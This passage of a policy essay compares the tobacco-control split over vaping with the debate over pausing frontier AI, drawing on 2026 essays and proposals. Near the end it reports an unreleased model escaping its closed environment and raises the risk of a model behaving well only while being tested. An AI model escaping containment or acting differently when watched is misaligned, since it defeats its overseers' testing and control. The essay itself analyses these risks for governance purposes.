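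The editorial's proposal for a joint campaign was a good idea, because it gave each camp something it wanted and made cigarettes the main target again. No such campaign seems to have followed at the time. Britain's 2026 law has a similar structure, with much stricter rules for cigarettes than for vapes, but there is no evidence that ministers took the idea from the editorial.

*Balancing Consideration of the Risks and Benefits of E-Cigarettes*, the essay by 15 researchers about the neglect of adult smokers, appeared in August 2021. All 15 were past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, the field's main scientific body. They included people from both sides of the 2014 dispute. Kenneth Warner and Robert West had signed the May letter, and Harry Lando had signed the June one. The essay made it harder to dismiss harm reduction as an industry idea, but it did not change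 the position of the large American campaign groups.

Micah Berman, Pamela Ling and Joanna Cohen answered it in the same journal in January 2022. Ling had signed the June letter, so the reply was a test of how far apart the camps still were. According to Filter's *Are We Seeing Early Signs of Common Ground in US Tobacco Control?*, they thought most scientists would agree that e-cigarettes had a place for adults trying to switch from smoking and that young people should not use nicotine. They wanted colleagues to stop sorting each other into "supporters" and "opponents". They also warned against treating e-cigarettes as the only solution to smoking, which Filter said no serious advocate had done.

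This exchange was much more civil than the one in 2014 and showed agreement about goals. But it left open the questions that governments had to decide, such as whether to allow fruit flavors. Which e-cigarettes adults should have access to is harder to agree on than whether they should have access at all.

In 2022, Warner, Cliff Douglas and two colleagues published detailed proposals in the journal Health Affairs. They proposed that only adult-only shops sell e-cigarettes, that the government limit flavors without banning them all, and that cigarettes be taxed more heavily than e-cigarettes. Christine Delnevo of Rutgers University supported the rule on shops. She had studied stores in New Jersey and found that underage customers could buy tobacco products more than 40 percent of the time.

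The plan asked both sides to give something up, and neither accepted it. The head of a vape manufacturers' association said the limits on shops went too far. The groups campaigning against vaping mostly ignored the plan. "There's been much less reaction to the paper than we'd hoped," Warner told Filter. He and Douglas, along with Steven Schroeder, a former president of a large health foundation, also tried for months to arrange a meeting with Michael Bloomberg, without success.

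Filter asked four of the campaign groups for comment, and none replied. They may have seen no need to debate because they were winning, as Filter suggested, but they may also have refused to talk to a publication whose owner had taken PMI's money. Douglas then took over PMI's former foundation, which WHO refuses to work with, so he was no longer well placed to bring the two sides together.

### What the split cost

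People in the movement believed the dispute had damaged their other work. One academic told Weishaar and colleagues that fighting about e-cigarettes had taken time away from work on taxes, media campaigns and stop-smoking services. A health service representative said vaping research had received millions of pounds that would otherwise have gone to work on tobacco. Others thought officials had found it harder to write rules when respected organizations gave them conflicting advice.

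These complaints are plausible but based on impressions, and several large measures went ahead while the dispute was at its worst. Delegates at the Moscow meeting argued over e-cigarettes but also unanimously adopted guidelines on tobacco taxes, according to SEATCA, a Southeast Asian campaign network. British health groups that disagreed about vaping had campaigned together for standardized cigarette packs, which Parliament approved in March 2015, less than a year after the letters. Britain also ranked first in a 2016 European comparison of tobacco control policies. Progress might have been faster without the dispute, but no one has measured by how much.

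A better test would compare how quickly countries adopted taxes, smoke-free laws and pack warnings before and after vaping became an issue. If the split did serious damage, progress should have slowed most where health groups were most divided. Countries also tend to slow down once they have adopted the easier measures, so the comparison would have to account for that.

From the mid-1990s until 2006, Philip Morris ran a plan called Project Sunrise, which aimed to weaken tobacco control by exploiting differences of opinion within the movement. Stella Bialous, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, told NPR that many of her colleagues saw the harm-reduction debate as a company strategy to "divide and conquer". The plan shows that Philip Morris wanted a divided movement, but not that it caused the disagreement, which has obvious causes of its own, such as uncertain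 evidence and different views of addiction.

Koddermann's email is the most direct evidence of what the industry gained, and it suggests that PMI did not depend on the split. The company also celebrated results in Moscow unrelated to e-cigarettes. Delegates had dropped a proposal to keep tobacco out of trade agreements, put off guidelines on testing cigarettes and weakened advice on moving farmers to other crops. The two camps did not disagree on these subjects, so PMI apparently won by lobbying governments. The e-cigarette dispute may have helped PMI indirectly by occupying people who would otherwise have opposed it.

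Organizations were best able to keep working together when they could campaign for a specific measure against cigarettes without first agreeing about vaping. In 2015, more than 120 organizations endorsed an ASH report on how to reduce smoking. Scottish health bodies later published the kind of consensus statement on e-cigarettes that had seemed impossible during the consultations, but by then Scotland already had a law. American groups have had a harder time, probably in part because the FDA decides on e-cigarettes one application at a time, and they have a new reason to fight after each decision.

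## What the vaping dispute can and cannot say about pausing AI

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have split much as the tobacco control movement did. Some want an AI pause, a halt to training more powerful systems for a set time or until developers meet stated safety conditions. Others want safer development, which means continuing to build AI while investing in safety work, testing and rules. Both groups worry most about superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at nearly every task. Nobody has yet shown how to make sure such a system would do what people want, a problem researchers call alignment.

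### The case for a pause

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model from 2023, "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control." It thinks individual countries should start now, but doesn't expect any to hold back for long while rivals continue, so it wants a global agreement. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, gives the main reason for one, which is that a superintelligence would threaten people everywhere no matter where it was built.

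Supporters of a pause also think alignment needs far more time than companies plan to give it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, work would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

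Some think slowing AI development is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would still be reckless, so the driver needs to stop. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argued that regulating AI too much would do very little harm compared with regulating it too little. Grace also thought a halt was unlikely to last forever, because people would not forget a technology with such large benefits.

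### The case for building more carefully

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He called for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

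Amodei still opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He thinks the likelihood of harm depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong.

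Amodei also thinks a careful company can improve its competitors. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then often become interested in the same practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics writer Decker (2026) gave a more commercial version of the argument. Precautions take money and time, and only a company with a lead can spare both. If the leaders paused, companies willing to take more risks would catch up.

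### Proposals in between

Several proposals fall between an immediate halt and unrestricted development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies published one, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in July. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published theirs, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30, the same day Amodei published his second essay. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory proposed a treaty that would trigger a pause under certain conditions. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, by the AI safety researcher Irving (2026), describes how a single company could pause.

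| Proposal | What would happen | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | The US government would support work on tools for slowing AI, without yet using them | Left open |
| Amodei | Testing, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | A government agency that could block training |
| OpenAI | Developers would pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating enough safeguards | Left open |
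| Existential Risk Observatory | Development would pause if the risks became unacceptable | AI safety institutes |
| Irving | One company would pause, and resume if others did not follow | The company |

According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the employees' letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on July 28 and later 1,171. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for "the technical and governance tools needed" to slow development if necessary, but did not ask for a pause.

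Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Lifland welcomed the idea but estimated that even a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs.

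OpenAI's plan has fewer safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pointed out that it includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. The education technology writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought it amounted to no limits at all. That may be too harsh, but outsiders would have little way to tell whether OpenAI was keeping to its limits.

### Comparisons with smoking

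Comparisons between AI and vaping seem to be rare. One appears in *AI and cigarettes*, an undated blog post about a suggestion that the Firefox web browser should offer safer AI tools because hundreds of millions of people use AI anyway. The blogger likened this to promoting "healthier cigarettes". According to the blogger, indoor bans and advertising rules were defeating smoking until vaping revived it and attracted people who would never have started.

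This history is mostly wrong. American smoking kept falling as vaping spread, and the evidence does not support the blogger's suggestion that vaping may be worse than smoking. The worry about new users is more reasonable and resembles the precautionary camp's concern about teenagers. But the post is about adding AI to ordinary software, which has little to do with whether companies should train more powerful systems.

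People arguing about a pause usually choose other comparisons. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes several from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared working for the more careful AI companies to supporting the less bad of two political parties, or to keeping nuclear weapons while enemies still have theirs. Pace preferred the analogy of a militia that plans to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterward.

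Most of these comparisons involve people who do something dangerous because they expect someone worse to do it if they don't. That argument has little place in the vaping dispute. The closest equivalent would be the campaign group ASH starting a cigarette company in the hope of making other cigarette companies behave better.

### What the two disputes share

Both disputes divide people who share an aim. Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) attacks the idea that safety-minded companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, but his first choice is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about pausing but supports his proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Similarly, the Scottish health organizations that thought they were bitterly divided over vaping agreed on age limits.

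Labels make this agreement harder to see. Alexander coined "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for a position he opposes, much as critics of the precautionary camp called it the abstinence camp. Irving objected that serious plans for a unilateral pause let the company resume if nobody follows. Mowshowitz (2026) criticized Alexander's essay at length in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but even he concluded that the practical differences were smaller than they might first appear. They are still substantial, since Amodei proposes waiting months and Lifland wants to wait years.

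People in both disputes have also used public statements to try to influence governments. The rival letters to WHO in 2014 made some signatories feel they had to choose a side. The AI employees largely avoided this by asking for the tools to slow down without saying when to use them. Amodei signed, and so did Leo Gao of OpenAI, who called the current competition a "deadly race" and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down". A government that built the tools would still have to choose between their views.

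Companies in both industries also pay for much of the work on making their own products safer. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a substantial part of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) argued that a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares should not decide how fast the industry goes, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. This argument resembles the case for keeping tobacco companies out of tobacco policy.

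AI companies have not behaved like the cigarette companies that denied for decades that smoking caused disease. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander noted that several AI leaders had warned about AI's dangers before they had companies to promote. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the concern, but it does not show that their safety measures are adequate.

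Finally, some people fear that producers become respectable when others work with them. Daniel Filan, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, observers might suspect that something had gone wrong. Tobacco control dealt with a similar fear by refusing the industry's money and avoiding its staff. That would be much harder in AI, because many of the people who know how to test the most powerful models work for the companies that build them.

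### Replacing a harm or adding one

The case for vaping starts with smokers, who would be replacing a much more dangerous product. A more powerful AI system usually replaces no such product. In the population sum, the only benefit comes from smokers who switch, and without them the result is −(v − g)r − g, which cannot be positive. This difference favors a pause, because the usual argument for harm reduction is not a reason to create a new danger.

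Supporters of safer development can reply that the sum counts only avoided harm from smoking, while AI could prevent many other harms. If a pause delayed a cure for cancer by five years, people would die whom the cure could have saved. But scientists could keep using existing AI systems during a pause on training. The pause would delay only the discoveries that need stronger systems, and nobody can say with much confidence how many of those there are.

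They can also argue that careless companies will build dangerous systems even if careful ones stop, so a careful company's AI replaces something worse, as a vape replaces a cigarette. The argument holds only if the careful company keeps the careless ones from building or using their systems. If it merely adds another powerful system, the result is more like dual use (vaping while continuing to smoke), which brings smokers little or no benefit.

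### Who bears the risk

Smokers who switch to vaping mostly risk their own health, so supporters of vaping can appeal to smokers' right to choose. An AI company cannot make the same appeal if its mistakes could kill people who never used its products. Tobacco also harms bystanders through secondhand smoke, but most of the people it kills chose to smoke, at least at first. The wider reach of AI risk is another reason to favor a pause, and an even stronger reason not to let companies decide alone.

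The best answer is that a pause would also harm people who had no say, such as patients waiting for a treatment, so either policy will harm someone without their consent. This does not settle which policy is better, but it strengthens the case for letting elected governments choose. Amodei and Lifland both want governments to have the power to block dangerous training, although Lifland expects officials to struggle to judge the risks.

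### Learning from mistakes

Tobacco researchers can find out that they were wrong by running trials of e-cigarettes and checking national surveys of how many people smoke each year. Governments can then change the rules, as Britain did when teenagers took up disposable vapes. Correcting a mistake can take decades, as it did with low-tar cigarettes, but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

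A good safety record would also be weak evidence that AI is safe. Suppose one group of experts thinks each new generation of AI has a 2 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 10 percent. Five generations would pass safely about 90 percent of the time if the first group were right, and 59 percent if the second were. Surviving all five would therefore raise the odds that the first group is right by only about half. If the second group were right, the world would have taken a 41 percent risk of catastrophe to get that evidence.

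This is one of the strongest arguments for a pause. Supporters of safer development can answer that smaller failures will probably come first, and that developers learn from them only by building and testing systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. Decker thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, which would leave some time to learn.

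How much this helps depends on whether stronger systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones. A system that could recognize a test and behave well only while being tested would give developers false confidence. Researchers could also study the failures of existing models during a pause, so learning from experience does not necessarily require training stronger ones.

### Temporary pauses

Members of the precautionary camp generally want nicotine use to end permanently. Most supporters of an AI pause want to stop only until certain conditions are met, so they are asking for less than it may seem. PauseAI would drop its demand once developers knew how to build AI safely, and Lifland would end the pause if negotiations failed. OpenAI's decision to stop some training shows that a company can survive a temporary pause, but it is weak evidence about whether a whole industry could stop for years.

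The main difficulty with a pause is deciding when to end it. A pause "until it is safe" could last forever if nobody agrees on what would count as proof, and the FDA's long delays over vapes show how a demand for evidence can itself become a barrier. Irving admitted that a conditional pause is not necessarily easier to arrange than a simple one, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing. Some people also want more than a short pause. Alexander's preferred plan, for example, includes the option of extending a global pause indefinitely.

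Restarting AI development after a pause could also be dangerous. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, quoted in PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures*, warned that computer chips would keep improving during a pause. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times as great after twenty. Lifting the pause all at once could then cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities. PauseAI replied that it also supports pausing relevant improvements in computing. Including these would reduce the problem but make the agreement much broader and therefore harder to reach.

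### Whether safety work speeds up AI

Research on safer vapes does not make cigarettes more dangerous, but in AI, safety and capability are harder to separate. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so its developer can earn more and build the next system sooner. Amodei acknowledged that being ahead gives his company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

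Mowshowitz made this objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic encourages other companies to match its safety practices, but also to race it toward superintelligence. If its practices are still far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, encouraging both does more harm than good. The objection is an argument for a pause, or at least for safety research that does not depend on leading the race.

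Alexander had already given a possible answer in October: a lead could provide time when it matters most. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants safety-minded companies to stop together just before AI becomes too dangerous. They would use their lead to work on alignment, with help from very advanced AI, and release a safer system at the last moment before their rivals caught up. He called the plan dangerous but could not think of a better one without a global pause.

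The plan relies on companies recognizing the right moment and stopping when they have the most to gain by continuing. AI companies could make their promises more credible by announcing in advance what would make them stop. The June 2014 letter to WHO similarly challenged tobacco companies to set dates for ending cigarette sales.

### Rival companies and countries

Competition gives supporters of safer development their best argument. When one country restricts vapes, smokers elsewhere are mostly unaffected, and the policy can still succeed or fail at home. In AI, a company or country that stops alone may only change who builds the dangerous system, and it might make the outcome worse if the least careful developer then takes the lead.

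This is a good objection to stopping alone and never resuming, but not to a global pause, which would bind everyone. It is also weaker against the plans Lifland and Irving describe. In a conditional pause, a leading company would give up some of its advantage for a chance that others would join. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how large the lead is, how likely rivals are to follow, and how quickly the company would notice if they did not.

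Much of the dispute over pausing AI also depends on how long alignment would take, and the history of vaping provides no evidence about that. In Alexander's examples, one safety-minded company has a six-month lead, or two have a joint lead of two months. His backup plan might be enough if researchers could solve alignment in that time. But if they need many years, as Lifland believes, no company has a long enough lead, and only an international agreement could provide the time.

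Everyone can also use competition as an excuse. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's backup plan was almost the same in practice as openly racing for national dominance. In both, a small group decides that it is the good side and hurries to build dangerous AI before anyone else. Its rivals can reason the same way. Alexander replied that he had always preferred a mutual pause, and that failing to get one does not oblige the better side to surrender. He is right about that, but Buterin's point is still a reason to keep seeking an agreement that rivals would also see as fair.

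### Lessons from one case

The vaping dispute cannot show whether an AI pause would be wise, and most of the differences above make mistakes about AI riskier. It may still help people argue about AI more productively. The suggestions below are inferences from one case, and what worked or failed in tobacco control might not do the same in AI.

Advocates should separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. People argued for years about whether e-cigarettes "work", but some meant helping people quit smoking and others meant helping them quit nicotine. How long AI alignment will take is a question of fact, though a very hard one. Values determine how long a delay in medical advances is acceptable for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Two people could agree that a five-year pause would lower the risk from 10 to 8 percent and still disagree about whether it was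 worth it, and more research would not settle their disagreement.

They should also disclose who pays them. Decker told readers that an AI company, Mechanize, had sponsored his essay against unilateral pauses, and said his views were independent of it. Employees who own shares in an AI company have a similar interest, and campaigners for a pause should name their donors too. But readers still need to check the argument itself. Brad Rodu had taken tobacco money and was still right about the timing error in the heart-attack study.

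People who disagree about a pause can campaign together for measures they all support. British health groups won standardized cigarette packs while still arguing about vaping. Lifland and Amodei already agree on mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further.

The two sides should agree on tests before they know the results. After vape companies had applied, the FDA angered them by changing what evidence it expected. For AI, a treaty like the one the Existential Risk Observatory proposed could specify in advance which findings would trigger a pause and which would end it. Companies could do the same for their own models.

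Choosing the tests will be difficult. Amodei wants an agency to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match, because this would reward companies for making models safer. Lifland thinks the science of assessing the models' risks is too weak for that and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power and waiting periods are easier to measure than safety, so they may be a better place to start.
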